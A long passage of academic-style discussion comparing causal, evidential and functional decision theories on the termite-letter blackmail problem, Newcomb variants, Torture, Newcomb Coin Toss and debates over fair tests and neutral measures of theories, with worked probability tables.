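Yudkowsky and Soares stress that CDT and FDT give the same advice for very different reasons. Suppose a homeowner has refused to pay and then found termites, and someone asks her what would have happened if she had paid. If she follows CDT, she will say that she would still have received the letter and had termites, but would be $1,000 poorer. The infallible predictor would then have made a mistake. If she follows FDT, she will say that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not written to her. Under either theory, she doesn't think that paying would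 have got rid of the termites.

FDT's answer changes if the termites depend on the prediction. Suppose the predictor writes to everyone, asks for $1,000, and has already put termites in the houses of those it expected to refuse. If its accuracy is R, someone who pays loses $1,000 plus (1 − R) × $1,000,000 on average, and someone who refuses loses R × $1,000,000. EDT and FDT both recommend paying when R is above 0.5005, while CDT still recommends refusing once the letter has arrived. This is Newcomb's problem with an infested house in place of an empty box (own derivation). The termites are in the past in both cases, so FDT must refuse in the original case because nobody put them there in response to a prediction.

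The tickle defence, which appeals to self-knowledge, doesn't stop an evidentialist from paying when the predictor is infallible. Whatever inclinations she could detect in herself, refusing would still mean that the predictor had foreseen a refusal. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she pays even if she already knows that she will. She avoids paying only if she gives paying a probability of zero, since EDT can't evaluate an act that she is certain not to perform.

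As in Newcomb's problem, the defence can work against a predictor who detects only her inclination. If she knows that inclination, her response gives her no further evidence about termites, so EDT recommends keeping the money (own derivation).

### What the predictor has to foresee

Yudkowsky and Soares say that replacing their infallible predictor with a fallible one is a trivial exercise. But their predictor, unlike Newcomb's, has to get two things right (own model).

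Let *p* be the probability that the house has termites, *s* the probability that the predictor is right about them, and R the probability that it is right about the homeowner's response. Assume that *s* is the same whether or not there are termites, that R is the same for both responses, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The predictor sends the letter when its two forecasts together imply that exactly one of the statements is true. One wrong forecast leads it to the wrong decision about sending, but two wrong forecasts cancel out. It therefore decides correctly with probability:

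a = sR + (1 − s)(1 − R)

It sends the letter with probability *a* if the letter would be true, and with probability 1 − *a* if it would be false. By Bayes's theorem, a homeowner who has received the letter should believe:

P(termites | letter, she pays) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

P(termites | letter, she refuses) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

EDT recommends paying when the second probability exceeds the first by more than the demand divided by the damage (0.001 here). The two accuracies affect this recommendation only through *a*. The table shows the results for *p* = 1% (own arithmetic).

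| s | R | a | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% | pays |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.11% | 8.8% | pays |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.92% | 1.08% | pays |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.98% | 1.02% | refuses |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% | 1% | refuses |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1% | 1% | refuses |

The last two rows show that skill at one forecast can't make up for guessing at the other. If either accuracy is one half, *a* is also one half, and the predictor is as likely to send a false letter as a true one. The homeowner then learns nothing about termites from receiving the letter or from her own response to it, so EDT recommends refusing.

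When both accuracies are above one half, the errors compound. The formula for *a* is equivalent to 2a − 1 = (2s − 1)(2R − 1), so a predictor that is right 60% of the time about the termites and 60% of the time about people does no better than one that is always right about the termites but right only 52% of the time about people.

Even so, the predictor doesn't need much skill. With a 1% chance of termites, EDT recommends paying once *a* is above about 0.513, which a predictor can reach by being right 58% of the time about whether there are termites and 58% of the time about whether the homeowner will pay. At that threshold, she pays $1,000 because paying lowers her estimate of the chance of termites by a tenth of a percentage point.

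The threshold depends on the disaster's prior probability. The last row below shows Soares and Fallenstein's case, where the demand is two-thirds of the damage (own derivation).

| Case | Chance of disaster | EDT pays if a is above | Accuracy needed if s and R are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termites | 50% | 0.5005 | 51.6% |
| Termites | 1% | 0.513 | 57.9% |
| Termites | 0.1% | 0.618 | 74.3% |
| Termites | 0.01% | 0.910 | 95.3% |
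| Scandal | 0.4% | 0.998 | 99.9% |

At a 50% chance of termites, the threshold for *a* is the same as EDT's threshold for R in Newcomb's problem. It rises as termites become rarer, because a person who is nearly certain at first that her house is sound needs stronger evidence for a refusal to pay to be terrible news. The researcher who demands $100 million has to predict almost perfectly, because the news must be worth far more to justify the price.

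### Honesty and coins

A fallible predictor would find it hard to be honest. With *s* and R both at 0.95, a homeowner who refuses to pay has only an 8.8% chance of termites after getting the letter, so more than nine in ten letters sent to such homeowners are false. A letter to one of them is more likely true than false only if *a* is above 1 − *p*, which is 0.99 in this example. That requires an accuracy of about 99.5% in both forecasts, although 58% is enough to get money out of an EDT agent (own derivation). An honest predictor would have to write that it *predicts* that exactly one of the statements is true.

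The predictor has grounds for sending the original letter only if it can foresee both the disaster and the response. It couldn't honestly send the letter if the disaster were a lightning strike on the house next month, or if the homeowner were going to decide whether to pay by tossing a coin that it can't predict.

A less honest predictor might guess how the coin will land and write anyway. Its guess is right half the time, so *a* is 0.5 and the letter provides no evidence about someone who uses the coin. But an evidentialist who already holds the letter won't choose to toss a coin, because paying has a lower expected loss. With both accuracies at 0.95 for people who make a definite choice, she expects to lose $2,059 if she pays, $87,779 if she refuses and $10,500 if she lets the coin decide (own arithmetic). The coin protects her only if, before the predictor makes its forecast, she has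 committed to using it.

A predictor can also be more accurate about one response than the other. Suppose it knows who has termites but expects everybody to pay. It then sends the letter to every homeowner without termites and to nobody with them. The letter therefore means that the house is sound whether or not the homeowner pays, so EDT recommends keeping the $1,000 (own example). The scheme works only if the homeowner's response is evidence about her house.

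### What payers lose on average

When both accuracies are 0.95 and the chance of termites is 1%, a homeowner who would pay gets the letter 89.7% of the time and pays about $897 on average. One who would refuse gets the letter 10.3% of the time and pays nothing. Both have the same $10,000 expected loss from termites. In general, the expected cost of a policy of paying is the demand multiplied by the probability of receiving the letter, and the policy doesn't reduce the expected termite loss at any accuracy (own derivation).

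FDT therefore recommends refusing whatever the predictor's accuracy, and so does CDT. Only EDT's answer changes with accuracy here, whereas in mechanical blackmail only FDT's did, and EDT and CDT always recommended paying.

A letter from an infallible predictor even helps refusers, because they learn for certain that they have termites. The predictor has no financial reason to write to them, since they won't pay, but it must write to them to keep its word about when it sends letters.

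*XOR Blackmail*, notes from a Harvard lecture by Melas Kyriazi (2023), gives a small example in which the homeowner's policy is to flip a fair coin. Termites have a probability of 10% and cost 100, and the sender asks for 10. Before the homeowner knows whether a letter has come, the coin result "pay" has an expected payoff of −19. Termites account for −10 of this, and the payment accounts for −9 because she makes it only in the 90% of cases where the house is sound. The result "don't pay" has a better expected payoff of −10.

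The exercise's answer reverses once the letter is taken into account. When a letter has come and the coin selects paying, there are no termites and the payoff is −10. If the coin instead selects not paying, there must be termites and the payoff is −100 (own calculation).

The tables in the notes make the letter depend on how the coin lands, so the coin in this exercise is pseudorandom to the sender, who can predict it. If the sender had to guess the result, a letter would be equally likely in every case, and after receiving one the homeowner would expect −20 from paying and −10 from refusing (own arithmetic). Refusing would then be better both before and after the letter.

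### The evidentialist's replies

An evidentialist can begin by pointing out that, for someone who receives the letter, paying is real evidence that her house has no termites. Suppose 10,000 homeowners would pay and another 10,000 would refuse, the predictor is infallible, and 100 houses in each group have termites. The predictor writes to 9,900 of the payers and 100 of the refusers. Among those who receive the letter, each payer loses $1,000 and each refuser loses $1,000,000. A homeowner who has received the letter is one of these people, and none of them who pay have termites.

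Across all 20,000 homeowners, however, the payers lose $109.9 million and the refusers lose $100 million (own example). The payers who receive letters do well only because the predictor wrote to payers with sound houses. The usual argument for EDT, that one-boxers end up richer, doesn't establish whether to compare all homeowners or only those who receive letters.

A causalist would want to compare payers and refusers whose houses are in the same condition. An infallible predictor makes this impossible among letter recipients, because none of the payers has termites and all of the refusers do. If the predictor sometimes errs, refusers are $1,000 better off whether or not they have termites. Causalists and evidentialists then disagree as they do about Newcomb's problem, except that here the people who follow EDT also do worse on average if we take the average before anyone receives a letter.

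The evidentialist's second reply is that she can protect herself in advance. Before any letter arrives, deciding to refuse is not evidence of termites, so EDT recommends committing to refuse, as CDT and FDT do. With an infallible predictor and a 1% chance of termites, she should pay up to $990 to bind herself. The commitment has to be binding because, if the letter came and someone offered to release her, EDT would recommend paying up to $999,000 for the release. Paying the blackmailer would then be evidence that she had no termites (own derivation).

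Commitment also does little for someone who first hears about the scheme when she opens the letter. She could follow EDT but choose her policy using the beliefs she held before the letter arrived, as Soares and Fallenstein suggest for CDT. She would then refuse. She would also leave the visible $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and refuse a sufficiently accurate mechanical blackmailer even after the program had started (own derivation). This change therefore abandons standard EDT's advice in several other cases, including some where EDT's critics think that advice is right.

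### Managing the news

David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news" and said that it commends the ostrich as rational. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for it, because FDT also recommends one-boxing and doesn't value an act for the news it brings. The termite letter is better evidence, because EDT's recommendation there differs from those of both CDT and FDT. Isaacs and Levinstein prefer their own case, Torture.

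In Torture, John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. He then goes through two rounds in a cell. In the first, a light flashes red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and with 10% probability if it landed heads; otherwise it flashes green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later flash is also red. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

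John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay the dollar, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, the light might be a second-round flash that he rigged, or one that would have been red anyway, so he should be less than 90% confident. EDT therefore recommends paying, provided he cares enough about avoiding torture. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar, since paying has no influence on the coin.

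Isaacs and Levinstein think this case is stronger than the termite letter because it needs no exotic predictor. John only has to know how he would behave. He also tampers directly with his own evidence, whereas the homeowner merely belongs to the group of people to whom the letter is good news. They mention that Arif Ahmed would reserve the word "ostrich-like" for a theory that recommended changing one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that made everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that taking the pill would be foolish, but they think John's payment is irrational whatever we call it.

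The termite letter has an advantage over Torture that partly makes up for its odd predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that requiring a choice to be ratifiable would plausibly change EDT's answer in Torture. Yudkowsky and Soares's homeowner pays even when she is sure that she will pay, so her choice is ratifiable.

Torture also relies on a disputed view about how people should reason when they don't know where they are in a story. Some philosophers hold that John learns only that he sees red at least once, and Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument fails if those philosophers are right. By contrast, a homeowner facing an ordinary predictor knows exactly where she is in the story.

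### If the predictor simulates the homeowner

If the predictor makes its forecast by simulating her, she may not know whether she is the real person or the simulation. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, starts from Neal's description of this uncertainty in Newcomb's problem. He says that it makes decision theories' reasoning "more updateless", meaning closer to choosing a policy before observing anything. If so, EDT might refuse to pay even without any commitment or repair.

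EDT's recommendation depends on the same dispute that affects Torture. Suppose the predictor runs one perfect simulation of the homeowner reading the letter, and the simulated homeowner is conscious and cares about the real homeowner's money. The simulated homeowner always sees the letter, while the real one sees it only if the predictor sends it. On the view that causes the problem in Torture, the homeowner learns only that someone in her position sees the letter, which was certain to happen. The probability of termites therefore stays at 1% whether she pays or refuses, so EDT recommends refusing.

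On the rival view, she should count the simulation and the real homeowner as separate people she might be. The chance of termites is then about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses. This gap is much smaller than 0% versus 100%, but still large enough for EDT to recommend paying. More simulations narrow the gap further, because she becomes more confident that she is a simulation, and a simulation sees the letter whether or not the house has termites. With twenty simulations, EDT recommends refusing on this view too (own derivation).

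Like Neal's argument, this reply works only against a predictor that uses conscious simulations, so it doesn't help Isaacs and Levinstein's John, whose captors don't simulate him.

A commenter in *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem*, an online discussion of Treutlein's post, defends EDT without appealing to simulations. The commenter compares blackmail to a violent attack and points out that attackers could target followers of CDT, or of any other theory, just as easily. On this view, an evidentialist who loses money to the scheme has met a blackmailer who targets evidentialists, and her losses don't show that her theory is worse than its rivals.

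## Do these problems test the theories fairly?

Causalists gave a similar defense when one-boxers began to tease them about money. David Lewis reported the taunt in 1981: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Both sides agree that one-boxers usually end up richer.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), separates two arguments behind the taunt. In the first, the rational act is the one with the highest expected return, which is one-boxing. But this expected return is calculated as in EDT, with probabilities conditional on the act, so a causalist has no reason to accept the premise. The second argument starts from a fact both sides accept, that followers of EDT end up richer than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem. The supposed best explanation is that EDT gives better advice.

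Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and James Joyce have another explanation for the difference, which is that the predictor rewards irrationality. By the time anyone chooses, most one-boxers face a full box and most two-boxers face an empty one. A two-boxer with an empty box gets $1,000, the most she could have got. A one-boxer with a full box gets $1,000,000 when she could have had $1,001,000. On this view, the one-boxer is richer because she had a better opportunity, even though she made worse use of it.

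Wells illustrates this with a game called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Every month, Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box and usually makes $1,000,000, while Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually makes $1,000. Blue is richer, but would have been richer still by taking both boxes. If Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack, Wells thinks this property explains the one-boxers' wealth just as eye colour explains Blue's.

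An evidentialist can accept what Wells says about Bluecomb, because EDT also recommends taking both boxes there. Blue knows her eye colour, so her choice gives her no evidence about the money. But someone facing Newcomb's predictor doesn't know what the scan found, and her choice is good evidence about it. The comparison shows that wealth can come from something other than good choices, but an evidentialist can deny that this happens in Newcomb's problem.

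In 2019, Ahmed attacked the "opportunity defence" using Frankfurt cases, which are examples from the debate about free will. In a typical case, a neuroscientist plans to make Jones press a button if he predicts that Jones won't press it unprompted. Jones presses it on his own, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Ahmed treats such cases as Newcomb problems because the neuroscientist acts on a prediction. He argues that anyone who keeps the opportunity defence has to say that certain opportunities exist in Frankfurt cases, which is awkward for a two-boxer who thinks Jones had no alternative.

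Even people who judge theories by success may not accept the one-boxers' argument for EDT. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that evidentialists' riches in Newcomb problems don't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalize.

### Rewarding an act or rewarding a theory

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad theory. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends the act that comes first alphabetically. The rule usually does badly, but its followers would prosper if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. Nobody would take their success as evidence that the rule is rational.

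Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A predictor who fined people for following CDT would be unfair. So would a mind reader who gave $1,000,000 to anyone who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the reward would depend on behaviour in a different problem. They think Newcomb's predictor is fair, since anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, whatever their reasons.

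Suppose the acts are "accept" and "refuse". If the predictor pays only people who choose alphabetically, someone who accepts for another reason gets nothing, so the problem is unfair. If the predictor pays $1,000,000 to everyone it expects to accept, the problem is fair. But EDT and FDT then also recommend accepting, so alphabetical decision theory has no advantage over them (own example).

Schwarz objects that "depends" is unclear in this definition. A causalist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. An evidentialist can take "depends" to include evidential dependence, and EDT will then often do better than FDT in fair problems. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many (but not all) fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

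Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who does the same thing as a copy of an FDT agent. The FDT agent always loses, while followers of CDT or EDT might win. The game seems to satisfy the definition of fairness, because the result in a given round depends only on what a player does and not on their reasons, but Yudkowsky and Soares find it intuitively unfair.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the FDT agent's result in this game with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes people for acting like a copy of a CDT agent. If the copies are exact and nobody can randomize, both agents lose. If each agent and her copy can toss separate fair coins to choose between two acts, each agent escapes punishment half the time (own derivation). But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to translate unfair problems for one theory into equivalent problems for another in general,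 or whether every unfair problem has such an equivalent. Their claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals in fair problems therefore relies on an unfinished definition of fairness. They report only that they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

A rule against randomizing is also hard to classify as fair or unfair. Under Nozick's rule, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose randomly. If one person takes one box because she had firmly decided to, and another does so because of a coin toss, only the first finds the million. If "behaviour" means the final act, the rule is unfair because it treats these two people differently.

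But this interpretation would also make Aaronson's rule unfair. His predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the person's probability of taking one box, so the firm one-boxer again has a better chance of finding it full than the coin-tosser. Almost any predictor that can't foresee the coin would be unfair in this sense. It seems better to count the probabilities with which someone chooses as part of her behaviour. Both rules are then fair, and anyone who dislikes Nozick's rule can avoid the penalty by not randomizing (own argument).

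The answer may be different for people who randomize without meaning to. If CDT leaves someone evenly balanced between two acts, and her mind then picks one at random, she may not be able to avoid the penalty without giving up CDT. She could complain that the predictor is punishing her for how she decides. Oesterheld and Conitzer treat randomizing as something a seller might detect, whether the buyer takes out a coin or thinks "Eeny, meeny, miny, moe", but only using the coin is clearly a separate act that the buyer could decide against.

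### Wells's coin toss

Lewis looked for a case in which two-boxers could taunt one-boxers for ending up poorer, and concluded that there wasn't one. If an evidentialist is certain that the predictor has richly rewarded people who make a particular choice, EDT already recommends that choice. Wells agrees about problems of that kind, but he thinks evidentialists can end up poorer in a problem where the predictor doesn't influence the prize.

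In the Newcomb Coin Toss problem, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You have to take the box, but you can choose whether to take it for free or pay $3,000. Nobody has an obvious reason to pay, and the coin gives everyone the same chance of the check.

After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether you will pay for the box and sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the predictor expects you to take it for free. It is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects you to pay. In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on. You may look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

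The table shows the average results for people who look at the light, if the predictor is always right (own arithmetic from Wells's set-up).

| | Light on | Light off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $3,000 for the box | gains $3,000 (25% of the time) | loses $3,667 (75%) | loses $2,000 |
| Takes it for free | gains $2,667 (75%) | loses $4,000 (25%) | gains $1,000 |

Paying is better news than taking the box for free whether the light is on or off, so an EDT agent who looks will pay the $3,000. Before looking, she foresees that she would pay and prefers not to, so she pays the $2,000 fee and takes the box for free without looking. She loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. FDT also recommends this, because the contents of the box don't depend on anyone's decision procedure (own derivation).

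The light is like the termite letter because both depend on a fact the agent can't influence and on a prediction of her response. A homeowner who follows EDT would likewise pay to avoid receiving the letter (own derivation).

Wells calculates that the argument still works when the predictor is 99% accurate, but with his sums it fails if the accuracy falls below about 96.8%. An EDT agent would then take the box for free after looking and would earn as much as a CDT agent. In general, she will pay for the box if the price is below:

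$10,000 × (2R − 1) / (3 + 4R − 4R²)

This is about $3,333 at an accuracy of 1, $2,381 at 0.9 and $505 at 0.6. If the box cost only $500, an EDT agent would pay for it even when the predictor was right only 60% of the time. She would also pay a fee to avoid looking, though a smaller one than with a more accurate predictor, and would end up poorer than a CDT agent by that amount (own derivation).

### Why the fee matters

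The fee lets Wells avoid a problem with Frank Arntzenius's earlier argument, which Ahmed and Price answered in 2011. In his example, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, you must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Before you choose, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win your bet.

If you know you will win, betting on the Red Sox gets you $2 instead of $1, and if you know you will lose, it costs you $1 instead of $2. EDT therefore always recommends the Red Sox, and its followers lose 70 cents per game on average. Arntzenius claimed that CDT's followers always bet on the Yankees and gain 70 cents per game on average.

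Wells reports the reply that people who bet on the Red Sox do better than others who heard the same news. According to this reply, they do worse only when results are averaged over both kinds of news, and EDT doesn't recommend betting on the Red Sox before hearing any news. Wells adds that a CDT agent who expects to lose can't confidently bet on the Yankees, because expecting to lose that bet is a reason to switch to the Red Sox, which makes her decision unstable, as in Death in Damascus.

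Newcomb Coin Toss avoids both difficulties. Taking the box for free is $3,000 better whatever the box contains, so CDT's advice is stable. The EDT agent also makes the losing choice before she has any news. When she pays the fee, she can calculate that a CDT agent in the same room will end up $2,000 richer on average.

An evidentialist may reply that she would do just as well as the CDT agent if she could bind herself to look at the light and then take the box for free. Wells answers that the CDT agent can't bind herself either, yet still does better, so this shared limitation can't explain why the evidentialist ends up poorer. He would excuse a theory whose followers need to bind themselves only if every theory had the same problem, and CDT doesn't have it in this case.

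### Ahmed's reply

Arif Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer. He argues that Wells's example can generate four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each of them. He adds that followers of EDT typically have better opportunities. He then offers another case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer.

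The main complaint, which Weatherson (2024) explains in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, is that the two agents' decisions about whether to pay the fee are not comparable, because the agents have different beliefs about what they will do next. The EDT agent expects to pay $3,000 for the box if she looks at the light, and the CDT agent expects to take it for free.

Looking at each decision separately is consistent with this complaint. At the first stage, looking is worth −$2,000 to someone who expects to pay for the box afterwards and $1,000 to someone who expects to take it for free. Paying the fee instead is worth −$1,000 to both. An EDT agent therefore wouldn't pay the fee if it expected to switch to CDT before the second stage, and a CDT agent would pay it if it expected to switch to EDT. At the second stage, people who pay for the box do better on average than people who saw the same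 light and didn't pay. So EDT does no worse at either stage when we compare agents with the same beliefs and the same news, but its followers lose money over the whole sequence (own arithmetic).

Whether this answers Wells depends on what we are evaluating. Someone who wants advice for one decision can set aside the later choices, which she can't yet control. But an EDT agent expects to pay for the box only because she will follow EDT. If we treat that expectation as part of her circumstances, we leave out the effect of EDT that Wells wants to test.

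Weatherson objects to Ahmed more directly. In Newcomb's problem, too, the CDT agent expects an empty box while the EDT agent expects a million dollars. If different expectations make it unfair to compare the agents' wealth, the original argument for one-boxing is also unfair. An evidentialist who uses Ahmed's reply against Wells therefore has to explain why it doesn't apply to the argument for one-boxing.

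### A case with the same beliefs

Weatherson also describes a game in which the agents' beliefs are the same when their choices diverge. You see the result of a fair coin toss and publicly announce "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed. The demon has already predicted your strategy, meaning what you would announce after heads and what you would announce after tails. If the announcement doesn't help, it guesses at random. The payoffs to you, in units of utility, are:

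| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, your expected payoff depends on what the demon predicted you would say:

| Your announcement after tails | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
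| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

EDT compares the two cases where the prediction is right, and recommends Down because 44 is more than 34. Its followers get 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Weatherson compares this with Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT, which adds up each row and recommends Up because 74 is more than 66. Gallow's followers always announce Up, so the demon has to guess. They sometimes get 400 after heads, and average 127.

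FDT also recommends Up, if the agent counts how its choice affects what would have happened after heads (own derivation). EDT's followers do better after tails, getting 44 against an average of 34, but they do worse overall because the demon knows that they choose Up only after heads.

Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is better than EDT. If the prize of 400 were less than 60, EDT's followers would have the higher average, but neither theory's recommendation would change. The prize can be won only after heads, when both theories recommend the same act, so Weatherson finds it strange to use its size to decide which theory gives better advice after tails. He thinks a comparison of long-run wealth is about which theory you would have been best off adopting at the start. EDT and CDT evaluate a choice only by what can still follow from it, so he thinks evidentialists can't consistently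 rely on such comparisons. He leaves open whether defenders of theories such as Levinstein and Soares's can use them.

### Losing when you could walk away

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose a narrower test. They agree that no theory's followers can earn the most in every possible problem, because someone can always reward the followers of a rival theory. They look instead for voluntary losses, in which an agent loses money although she could have walked away with no loss. Rewarding the followers of another theory doesn't force anyone to take such a loss.

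Newcomb's problem doesn't meet this standard. A two-boxer still gains $1,000, and she won't pay more than that to play because she expects the opaque box to be empty. In Adversarial Offer, she can keep her money but chooses to buy a box that probably holds nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that such voluntary losses are also a more serious problem in practice. Few people will ever meet Newcomb's predictor, so a causalist might accept a small chance of missing a million dollars. But if a theory leads its followers to hand money to a seller, sellers have a reason to set up such offers.

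A causalist may reply that CDT wasn't designed for people whose choices a seller can predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this reply to complaining that a car was tested underwater. They find little to argue against in it, but expect most decision theorists to dislike it. Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causalists use to show the merits of their theory, so a causalist who excludes one because of the predictor would have trouble keeping the other. Even if CDT didn't apply to predictable agents, we would still need a theory that did, for instance to advise a computer program whose code other people can read.

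A causalist can also deny that losing money in such schemes shows irrationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility. They find it odd to accept these arguments in general but reject them when they count against CDT.

The standard is easiest to apply when walking away has the same result in every possible state. Someone who refuses to buy either box in Adversarial Offer keeps exactly what she had, whatever the seller predicted. The other cases are less clear (own application):

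- In the termite letter, a causalist will say that the homeowner gives away $1,000 when she could keep it. An evidentialist will say that she can't walk away without loss, because a refusal would almost certainly mean termites.
- In Newcomb Coin Toss, you can't walk away at all, because you have to take the box and it may contain an invoice. The EDT agent wastes $2,000, but the case doesn't strictly meet Oesterheld and Conitzer's description.
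- In the coin bet from the discussion of Bomb, an FDT agent who has lost pays $1 that she could refuse to pay. This is a voluntary loss if we start counting after the coin lands. If we start before, she gains 50 cents on average.

CDT therefore clearly fails the test in Adversarial Offer, but in other cases the result depends on what we compare the loss with and when we start counting.

### Three ways to count the money

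These disputes are about which of three ways to compare the theories' results. We can assign each theory to a random group of people before the prediction, then compare the groups' average wealth. We can compare only people who have observed the same thing by the time they choose. Or we can ask how well each person used her options, holding fixed whatever her choice couldn't cause.

The table shows which theories do best by each standard when the predictor is accurate enough for each theory to give its usual advice. In the transparent version, the person sees two full boxes, and in the last two columns she has received the letter (own comparison).

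| Standard | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Termite letter | Mechanical blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wealth ex ante | EDT and FDT | FDT | CDT and FDT | FDT |
| Average wealth among people who observed the same thing | EDT and FDT | CDT and EDT | EDT | CDT and EDT |
| Best use of the options available | CDT | CDT and EDT | CDT and FDT | CDT and EDT |

FDT does best in every column of the first row, EDT in every column of the second, and CDT in every column of the third. This is expected, because each standard closely matches how one theory evaluates choices.

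The first standard requires groups that were alike before they adopted a theory. Most people who already one-box in Bluecomb might have blue eyes, so averaging their wealth would make one-boxing look profitable. Randomly assigned groups would have the same mixture of eye colours, and the two-boxers would be $1,000 richer (own example). A causalist can accept this comparison as a guide to which habits to teach people before the prediction, but not to what they should do afterwards.

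The second standard also creates a problem for evidentialists. EDT's followers will pay to avoid seeing what is in the opaque box, and Wells points out that someone who looks and still takes only that box will be richer on average, because she doesn't pay. Wells calls that person's theory "insane", but a functional theorist would also leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An evidentialist who argues from average wealth has to explain why the person who looks isn't more rational, since she ends up richer.

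A causalist's standard rules out these comparisons, but it also means that in almost every problem of this kind, CDT's followers can end up poor without this counting against the theory. A buyer who lost money a hundred times in Adversarial Offer could still say that she had used her options well each time, according to CDT's calculation.

### Is there a neutral measure?

Caspar Oesterheld claims in an essay that there is no agreed measure for comparing decision theories, even within a single problem. He suspects that choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a theory, because a plausible measure is fairly easy to find for each plausible theory. The table above supports him, at least for these four problems.

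Nobody disputes how much each outcome in these problems is worth. The two sides disagree about whose results to compare, as they do with the termite letter, so the stated amounts alone don't supply a measure for testing the theories.

The essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. It compares the dispute to an argument about the best programming language, where people first have to say what they want the language to do. The lack of a neutral measure of wealth doesn't establish this conclusion, because philosophers also judge theories by general principles and by their advice in particular cases, such as Bomb, and a theory might be correct even if comparing wealth couldn't show it. But without such a measure, the argument that a theory's followers end up richer can't settle the question unless both sides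 already agree on whom to compare.

A theory can also fail by its own standard, and showing this requires no such agreement. Wells points out that EDT isn't "self-recommending", a term from Brian Skyrms. In Newcomb Coin Toss, an EDT agent who could make sure that she followed CDT would do so. Wells allows that this is sometimes reasonable, for instance if she expects to become irrational, lose information or change her values, but none of these applies in his problem.

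CDT has the same trouble. Its followers would pay to become one-boxers before Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast, and in the two-day version of Adversarial Offer they would pay to avoid making their own next decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT never recommends abandoning itself in fair problems. An FDT follower who received the blackmail letter wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because she would consider the extra blackmail that such a habit attracts. This is an advantage over CDT and EDT, but it depends on a definition of fairness that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't finished. Whether a theory ever recommends abandoning itself is also a fairly weak test, since a theory could pass by recommending that people always follow it, however bad its other advice was (own example).
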